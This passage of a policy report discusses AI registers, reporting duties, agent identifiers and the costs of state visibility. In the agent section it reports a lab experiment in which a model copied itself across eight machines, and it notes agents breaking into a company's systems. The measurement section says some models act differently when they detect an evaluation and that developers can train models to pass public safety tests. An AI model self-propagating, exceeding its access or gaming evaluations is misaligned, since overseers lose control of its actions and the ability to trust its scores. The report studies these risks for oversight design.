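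Filing was voluntary, and neither of the two federal police forces had an entry. The researchers find this suspicious because of credible reports that German police use AI. But the news report they cite is about a state force, so it doesn't prove that the federal forces had any AI use to register. Critics of the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers had similarly noticed that they listed routine municipal uses but left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud and predictive policing.

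Registers may still do some good inside government. A 2024 Dutch study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, which Peljto and colleagues describe, found that filling in the registration form made civil servants think about whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. It also found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

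Even when agencies must report their use of algorithms, the results can be hard to interpret. New York City law requires annual reporting on the algorithms its agencies use, and the city relies on the agencies to report them, a practice mentioned in a state audit described by City & State (2026). The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting, more AI, or both.

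### Eighteen audits in New York

New York City tried to make private employers' use of AI visible without a central register. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers automated tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

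For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

This may not be the mass lawbreaking it appears to be. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets this test, and two employers could use identical software with only one of them covered. Of 26 firms that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

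An outsider who finds no notice therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool is exempt. The study calls this "null compliance". Nobody knows how many of the 267 employers had a covered tool. If 20 per cent did, or about 53, the share that complied by posting an audit was

14 ÷ 53 ≈ 26%

If 80 per cent did, it was about 7 per cent, and if only the 14 did, every employer complied.

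The audits that employers did post were suspiciously favourable. An audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the most-selected group's. If a tool passes 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 posted ratios were below 0.8. But auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

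Employers have a plain reason to keep a bad result to themselves, because a rejected applicant could use it in court. The largest fine for one continuing violation is

$1,500 × 365 = $547,500

a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. The risk of being fined was also small, because enforcement depended on complaints and the researchers knew of none.

More audits appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public reports and had found 44 by early November 2024, covering 116 audits. That is still few for a city of New York's size, but we can't judge how low the number is without knowing how many employers use covered tools.

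The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was in a better position to find out. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of those calls never reached the department.

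Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department received very few complaints and hadn't checked whether its intake system was catching them. Even a perfect system would probably have received few, because applicants who aren't notified that software rejected them don't know they may have reason to complain.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to ask employers for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities. Changing the law could help more. The city could require every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it used such a tool and, if it considered the tool exempt, why, like the declaration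 suggested earlier for frontier models.

### Filing before launch

China gets more filings by making them a condition of reaching the public. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the provider's name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment. Since August 2023, generative AI services with the same potential have also needed a security assessment, which in practice takes place before launch. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those sampled. The criteria for acceptable answers cover political content, so the system is a tool of censorship as well as safety.

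The regulator counted 302 filed generative AI services at the end of 2024, 238 of which had filed that year. Another 105 products running on already filed models had gone through a simpler local registration. The totals must be much higher by now.

The fines for not filing are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) under the 2022 rules, but the regulator can also stop a service. App stores also have a reason to check for filings if they risk trouble for hosting unfiled apps, and Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the 2023 rules took effect. The filing requirement works because customers have to be able to find a public service, so officials can find it too. The generative AI rules don't apply to a company that only uses a model in-house, so the filings reveal little about AI in factories, offices or laboratories.

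The EU's register is a database of "high-risk" systems, meaning those for listed uses such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. A provider must register itself and its system before putting the system on the market. Public bodies that use such a system must register too, but private organisations need not. A job applicant could therefore look up a hiring tool in the database without learning which private employers use it. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

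In February 2026, Peljto and colleagues found no working public version of the database. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, then postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The database may stay nearly empty until December 2027.

The Act also lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even if its use is listed, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. As passed in 2024, the Act required the provider to register such a system anyway. The European Commission's draft of the Omnibus would have dropped that requirement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) describes the requirement as still in force, but cites the original Act rather than the amendment. The requirement is useful because it gives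 the authorities a list of providers that have exempted themselves. New York City has no such list, so it can't tell who is exempt and who is evading the rules.

### What staff don't tell their employers

An organisation can only register the AI it knows about. If a ministry compiles its entry by emailing department heads, it will miss the caseworker who pastes letters into a chatbot on a personal phone. It may also miss AI added by an update to its word processor or payroll system. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to look for AI features inside ordinary software as well as in specialised hiring tools.

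Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations use AI agents that nobody approved, often without their directors' knowledge, but they offer no figures. Surveys suggest the problem is widespread. Microsoft and LinkedIn reported in 2024 that 78 per cent of people who used AI at work had brought their own tools. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57 per cent of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work.

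These percentages measure different things, and neither is quite what a regulator needs. An employee can bring a personal tool with a manager's approval, or conceal the use of a tool that the company bought. Using a chatbot to tidy up an email would not belong on most registers anyway. People who fear dismissal may also lie in a survey, and the companies behind both surveys sell AI products or advice about them. Both surveys largely predate the spread of agents.

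Researchers have a way of asking about hidden behaviour that protects the person answering. Each employee privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 70 per cent say "yes", about 50 points come from the coin, so the share with undeclared AI is roughly

(0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 40%

and no single "yes" gives anyone away. An authority could use this to estimate how much a register leaves out, but not to fill in the missing entries.

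An employer can search its network logs for visits to chatbot websites and its expense claims for subscriptions. This would not reveal chatbot use on an employee's phone, and it could easily miss a model running on a laptop. Fining a company for each undeclared tool it discovers could discourage its managers from looking, a response that *Null Compliance* calls deliberate ignorance. Requiring companies to make a reasonable search, with no punishment for staff who come forward, would probably uncover more.

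### Giving each agent a name

AI agents that buy tickets, send invoices or negotiate prices deal with other parties, who can ask whom the agents act for. An agent identifier is a label that can provide this information. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reviews proposals for identifiers, logs of agents' actions and real-time monitoring. The simplest identifiers disclose only that an AI agent is involved. More ambitious ones link the agent to a legally responsible person or company and to a record of what it is permitted to do.

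*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how the check could work. Agents would act through a new kind of legal entity, and a national register would list each entity's owners and its public key, a long number that anyone may look up. The agent signs its messages with a matching private key that it keeps secret. A seller can use the public key to confirm in milliseconds that the signature is genuine, but not to forge one. An agent that hands part of a job to another can issue it a limited token, which the seller can trace back to the same entity. The register then doesn't need a separate entry for every copy of a program that may exist for only a few seconds.

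The legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes several levels of registration, as Blycha and colleagues explain. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. The next level would record its function, the company that deployed it, the data it may use and how independently it acts. In return, the company would get some legal protection. The top level would require a bond, which is money set aside in case the agent does damage. Companies would therefore gain something by filing, unlike employers under Local Law 144, whom openness could only hurt.

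Identifiers also bring in a third party with its own interest in checking them. A bank that may have to refund a fraudulent payment has good reason to turn away an agent that can't show who owns it, and the bank can check at every transaction rather than once a year. Similarly, the Ecuadorian buyers named their suppliers because doing so lowered their own tax.

A valid signature shows which key signed a message, but not that the agent behaved well or that nobody stole the key. Kolt notes that agents act too fast and in too many places for traditional monitoring, that researchers still understand little of how the underlying models work, and that outsiders know little about how companies test them.

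A more basic limit is that an agent can operate without an identifier. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, used websites by typing, clicking and scrolling much as a person does. If a website requires identifiers only from agents, someone with bad intentions will have their agent pose as a human customer. The website could prevent this by asking human visitors to identify themselves too, but that is a far larger step than registering software.

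Blycha and colleagues, who propose a registry, concede that its protection depends on the share of agents that are registered. If most shops and banks refused unregistered agents, a fraudster's agent would have fewer places to operate, but it could still use the rest. An agent that breaks into a system bypasses this check, so the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's systems would have had no reason to present a credential.

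An agent that copies itself may have no owner who could register it. Blycha and colleagues describe an experiment by Anthropic in which the researchers made the break-in step trivially easy and gave an openly available model a network of eight machines. In four of five trials, the model spread to all eight. The registry that Blycha and colleagues propose would only let other parties refuse such an agent when it tried to buy computing power or sell its work, and would not stop it from taking over a device.

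## When does making AI visible do harm or defeat itself?

Better registers could close some of these gaps, but collecting more information is also risky. Officials can damage the thing they measure, overlook an important report among thousands of trivial ones, or lose their records to someone who misuses them. The people they watch may start writing less down, and the officials may escape scrutiny themselves.

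### Working to the measure

In the 1790s France began taxing houses by the number of their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. Scott writes in Cato Unbound that peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, and that rural health suffered for more than a century. The state could recover lost revenue by charging more for each opening, so officials looking at the tax figures had little reason to notice the harm.

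In the German forests, officials caused the damage themselves by replanting to match Beckmann's tables. Trees of a single species and age were more vulnerable to disease and storms, and clearing the underbrush and fallen wood removed much of the wildlife that kept the soil fertile. Yields stayed high for nearly a century, so here too the damage did not show in the official figures.

A safety test for AI could fail in a similar way. Suppose a regulator publishes 1,000 dangerous requests and expects a model to refuse 95 per cent of them. A developer whose model refuses 80 per cent could train it on the list until it refused 99 per cent. If the model then refused only 82 per cent of newly worded dangerous requests, it would pass the test with little real improvement.

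The best evidence that developers tailor their models to tests comes from tests of ability. Open-weight models lagged closed ones by almost twice as much on private questions as on public ones, which developers can train on. The evidence for safety tests is weaker. Some models behave differently when they detect an evaluation, so a good score can mislead even if the developer did nothing to inflate it. Illinois's auditors will judge whether a company followed its own framework, but people may come to treat a clean audit as proof that the company's models are safe.

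*Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024), an essay that applies Scott's ideas to software, describes Amazon drivers who hung smartphones in trees to trick the company's software and some restaurants that call themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to rank higher in search results. The essay also warns that AI tools can make something legible to a machine but not to the person in charge. This might happen to a regulator who relied on a model to summarise thousands of safety reports.

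These problems don't justify giving up measurement. The economist Donald Boudreaux, replying to Scott, points out that lenders can trust strangers partly because Social Security numbers identify them. Another participant, Timothy B. Lee, worries more about who sets the standard. A poor official standard may last for decades, whereas a poor private one can lose customers to a better one. For AI, this favours tests that regulators keep partly secret and replace often, although officials then can't easily compare this year's scores with last year's.

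### Too many reports

American banks must report transfers that look like money laundering. Takáts (2006) modeled this duty mathematically in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* and found that a higher fine for failing to report can reduce the number of criminals caught.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering. A bank can check each transfer for $18, and the check gives the right answer nine times in ten, so it flags 90 of the 100 criminal transfers and 90 of the 900 honest ones. Filing a report costs $100. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but it doesn't penalize false alarms.

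Half of the 180 flagged transfers are criminal, so the government concentrates on the flagged group. If it investigates 82 per cent of that group and 2 per cent of the other 820 transfers, it carries out 164 investigations and catches about 74 of the 100 launderers.

Now consider a transfer that passed the check. There is still a 10 in 820 chance that it is laundering, and a 2 per cent chance that the government investigates it. The bank will report it anyway if

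(10 ÷ 820) × 2% × fine > $100

which is true of any fine above $410,000. The bank then reports all 1,000 transfers, and the government has to choose among them blindly.

| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers caught by 164 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Doesn't check | 0 | 16 |
| $100,000 | Checks, and reports flagged transfers | 180 | 74 |
| $1 million | Checks, and reports everything | 1,000 | 16 |

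American data from around 2000 fit this pattern. Fines and restitution rose about six-fold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports banks filed each year grew by about 20,000 annually in the late 1990s and 45,000 annually after 2001, while prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The Treasury's financial crime office complained in 2005 that banks seemed to be filing reports whether or not they suspected anything. This evidence is only suggestive, because prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks, and nobody knows how much laundering there was.

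Stricter enforcement doesn't always have this effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Inspections may avoid the problem that high fines create because an inspector can see whether a bank checks its transfers properly.

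A flood of AI incident reports is still conjecture. California defines a critical incident so narrowly that the state may receive no reports in a year. If legislators widened the definition, developers could have an incentive to over-report. If a report cost $5,000 to prepare and the penalty for omitting one were $1 million, a developer would save money on average by reporting any event with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to that penalty. Bad publicity would discourage reporting. AI reports also contain more information than Takáts assumes, since California's form asks for a description of the event and why it qualifies. Officials can use these answers to decide which reports to read first.

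Takáts predicts that technology will worsen the problem by making reports cheaper to write. If a language model cut the cost of a bank's report from $100 to $10, the fine at which the bank reports everything would fall from $410,000 to $41,000. The $100,000 fine that worked well in the table would then be too high. Takáts suggests lower fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. A fee seems unwise for AI incidents, because it would discourage voluntary disclosures like the one from OpenAI that led Anthropic to search its own logs. A form on which developers grade the severity of each incident would address the same problem without discouraging disclosure.

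### Records in the wrong hands

The worst misuse of official records has involved lists of people. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes ten cases in which officials used population data in serious human rights abuses, or tried to build systems that invited such use.

Before Germany invaded, the Netherlands had built a register that followed each resident "from cradle to grave". By early 1941 its head, J. L. Lentz, had adapted it to create registers of Jews and Gypsies. About 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 per cent of Jews in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. Those countries differed in other ways, so the register can't explain the whole gap. Stronger evidence comes from within the Netherlands, where Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees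 had avoided registration.

Records can endanger people even without naming them. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, which helped soldiers round them up. The bureau's director was willing to ignore the confidentiality law, and Congress soon suspended that protection for the war. Seltzer and Anderson later reported that in 1943 the bureau also gave the Secret Service names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, DC. In their 2001 paper on twentieth-century cases, they found that career ambition and professional enthusiasm explained officials' cooperation better than ideology did.

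A register of AI developers poses little danger of this kind because it lists companies. Records of what people type into chatbots are more dangerous because they can reveal a person's health, religion or politics. Even a table showing how many users in each neighbourhood had asked about claiming asylum could serve the same purpose as the block maps, and regulators don't need one to find out who is training a large model.

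The surest safeguard is not to collect dangerous information. The Dutch removed religion from their census and population register after the war. Statisticians can also survey a sample instead of everyone, blur the details, or split the records up. One survey kept its answers and its respondents' names in separate files, and stored the file linking them in another country, where domestic courts could not reach it. But blurred or missing data are also less useful for honest purposes, including detecting discrimination.

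Companies have a different fear, which is that a regulator will lose their secrets. Suppose five developers each face a 2 per cent yearly chance that someone steals their most valuable files. If a regulator keeps copies with the same level of security, each company's risk rises to

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

and one successful break-in at the regulator exposes all five. For this reason, an authority should avoid holding weights or training methods that its inspectors could examine at the company. Reports on a developer's finances or total compute would be much less useful to a thief.

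A government may also become hostile to a company it regulates. In August 2026 a federal district judge ruled that the Trump administration's actions against Anthropic, including a Pentagon decision to label it a supply-chain risk, were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). A company in that position has good reason to hesitate before telling the same government frankly about its weaknesses. But the company's protection came from the court, and keeping confidential safety reports from officials would not have prevented the dispute, because the Pentagon didn't need one to apply the label.

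### Writing less down, or going elsewhere

People who dislike being watched can hide their activity or move it elsewhere. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* (Alston and Carugati, 2026) describes how more residents of several American states have turned to virtual private networks, which hide a user's location from a website, because those states now require some sites to check visitors' ages. In response, legislators in some states are considering limits on the networks themselves. Research by the economist Alessandro Peri and colleagues, described in a University of Colorado Boulder article (2026), examines how rules against money laundering in one part of the world can cause it to take hold elsewhere, in different forms.

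In AI, the best-documented example is Chinese developers' move to data centres abroad. They were responding to limits on buying chips, not to a duty to report, so this is not evidence that registers drive developers away.

There is some evidence that companies avoid creating or publishing awkward records. Lawyers commonly advise clients not to put dangers in writing, and some New York employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it. Outsiders can only guess whether the new state laws have led frontier developers to run fewer tests or keep fewer logs. A drop would be hard to detect because outsiders don't know what the companies recorded before.

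California's law gives developers a reason to look less closely, because its reporting duties depend largely on what they have already assessed or noticed. In Takáts's model, by contrast, a bank pays the fine even if it never checked the transfer. A legislature could copy this by penalising developers who fail to make a reasonable search.

It could also require them to keep certain logs. A company that had deleted its transcripts might never have found a break-in like Anthropic's in January. Developers use logs to find faults, so they seem unlikely to delete them all. Requiring them to keep every customer's conversations would create the sort of archive that Seltzer and Anderson warn about. Limiting the requirement to safety tests and agents used in-house would preserve the records that mattered in 2026, with far fewer private conversations among them.

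### The secret testing framework

The public can learn very little about what officials are doing, even when those officials learn a great deal about companies. The White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing new AI models around 1 August 2026. Two days later, Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

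Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch now decides which companies may release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

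The two sides then agreed on a narrower request covering the framework's text, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the names of the "trusted partners", and the legal authority for the arrangement. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list the government had to provide instead. The list includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government withheld under exemptions for classified material, information protected by other laws, and internal or privileged communications.

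Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the testers had found. But these risks don't explain why the public can't know the legal basis for the reviews or which companies take part. Without those facts, a rival can't tell whether officials treat companies alike, and a customer can't tell whether a model on sale has been reviewed. Courts can sometimes resolve disputes over secrecy by reading the documents in private and ordering the release of the harmless parts.

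The Defense Department faces a similar suit for refusing to tell a news organisation how senior military officials use generative AI tools, according to the Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026).

### How much should a state see?

Alston and Carugati argue more generally for limits on what the state sees. They use "opacity" for the share of life that in practice stays out of the state's view, whether because of law, technology or people's own choices. A democratic state needs information to collect taxes and protect people, but it also needs their trust, which it can lose by watching them too closely.

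Their central argument is that giving the police too much access to information has longer-lasting effects than giving them too little. If a court allows too little access, a later government can easily expand it. If it allows too much, a later limit usually applies only to new collection. The old data remain, other agencies may have copies, and decisions based on the data stand. Even if lawmakers made both mistakes equally often, the amount the state can see would keep growing. They think the danger is greatest when that growth speeds up, because courts and legislatures can't keep up.

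American telephone records illustrate the first part of this. The government was collecting them in bulk by 2006, the public found out in 2013, and Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one in 2015. In 2018 one provision of the narrower law still produced more than 434 million records. But nobody has measured *O* over time, and Alston and Carugati take most of their examples from American surveillance, so the accelerating decline remains a theory.

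The argument is strongest for users' conversations and much weaker for the names of companies training very large models, since listing those companies barely affects anyone's privacy. Alston and Carugati want an open political process, rather than a series of agency decisions, to determine how much opacity to allow, and they don't propose an amount themselves. New York's register meets this standard because a legislature enacted it in public, but the White House framework does not, regardless of what the seven pages contain.

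Technology may ease the conflict in some cases. With a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, a developer might one day prove that its training compute was below 10²⁶ FLOP without disclosing the figure. The proof would be only as reliable as the chip records it used. Alston and Carugati add that such tools can confirm a specific fact but can't determine whether the state is entitled to ask about it. By making each check feel harmless, the tools might lead people to accept checks they would otherwise resist.

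The case against too much opacity is that it also shelters private power. In Cato Unbound's *Perhaps. And Sometimes*, DeLong gives an example from 542, when the emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were hiring away his soldiers as private enforcers. Anoup, a tenant of one such landlord, Flavius Apion, wrote to him begging for mercy because his cattle had died and he couldn't pay his debts. Anoup was legally free but called himself a "wretched slave". The state could see little of what happened on Apion's estates, and DeLong doubts that Anoup found this liberating.

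The example supports DeLong only in part. Justinian knew enough to describe the abuse and threaten the landlords with confiscation. His deeper problem, as DeLong says, was that Apion had also headed the imperial bureaucracy. Better records would have helped little while the people who kept them worked for the man they needed to restrain. Agencies that oversee AI companies have a milder form of this problem, since they recruit from the same small group of experts as those companies.

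In his answer to his critics, Scott accepts that private power is dangerous. He compares large firms to the pirate bands that became the early Malay states by seizing a river and charging traders to pass. He argues that in modern democracies such firms use their wealth to influence legislation and regulatory agencies. If he is right, giving a regulator more information won't restrain the largest companies unless the regulator is also independent of them.

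### Do reporting duties protect large companies?

A common objection is that the largest developers can tolerate reporting duties because the duties hurt smaller rivals more. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A cost of $2 million a year would be 20 per cent of revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million, 0.4 per cent for a company that earns $500 million, and 0.004 per cent for one that earns $50 billion.

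Firms have changed their minds about burdensome rules before. Lee recounts that Bill Gates warned in 1991 that a large company could use software patents to take other firms' profits. Microsoft later acquired many patents, threatened to sue sellers of the free Linux system, and lobbied for software patents.

The usual answer is to exempt small firms with a threshold. Under California's $500 million revenue test, the start-up in the example would be exempt from the main duties, and the cost to a company just over the line would be modest. Growing companies can still have an incentive to stay below a threshold, as French firms did by staying at 49 employees. Increasing the duties gradually would weaken that incentive, but smaller companies would then have to do some of the paperwork.

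Exempting small firms doesn't help when a rule favours big ones directly. The clearest AI example so far is the November 2026 chip rule, which has exemptions for American cloud companies. Those companies have to file monthly reports, but this is less of a burden than the licence a competitor in Singapore has to wait for.
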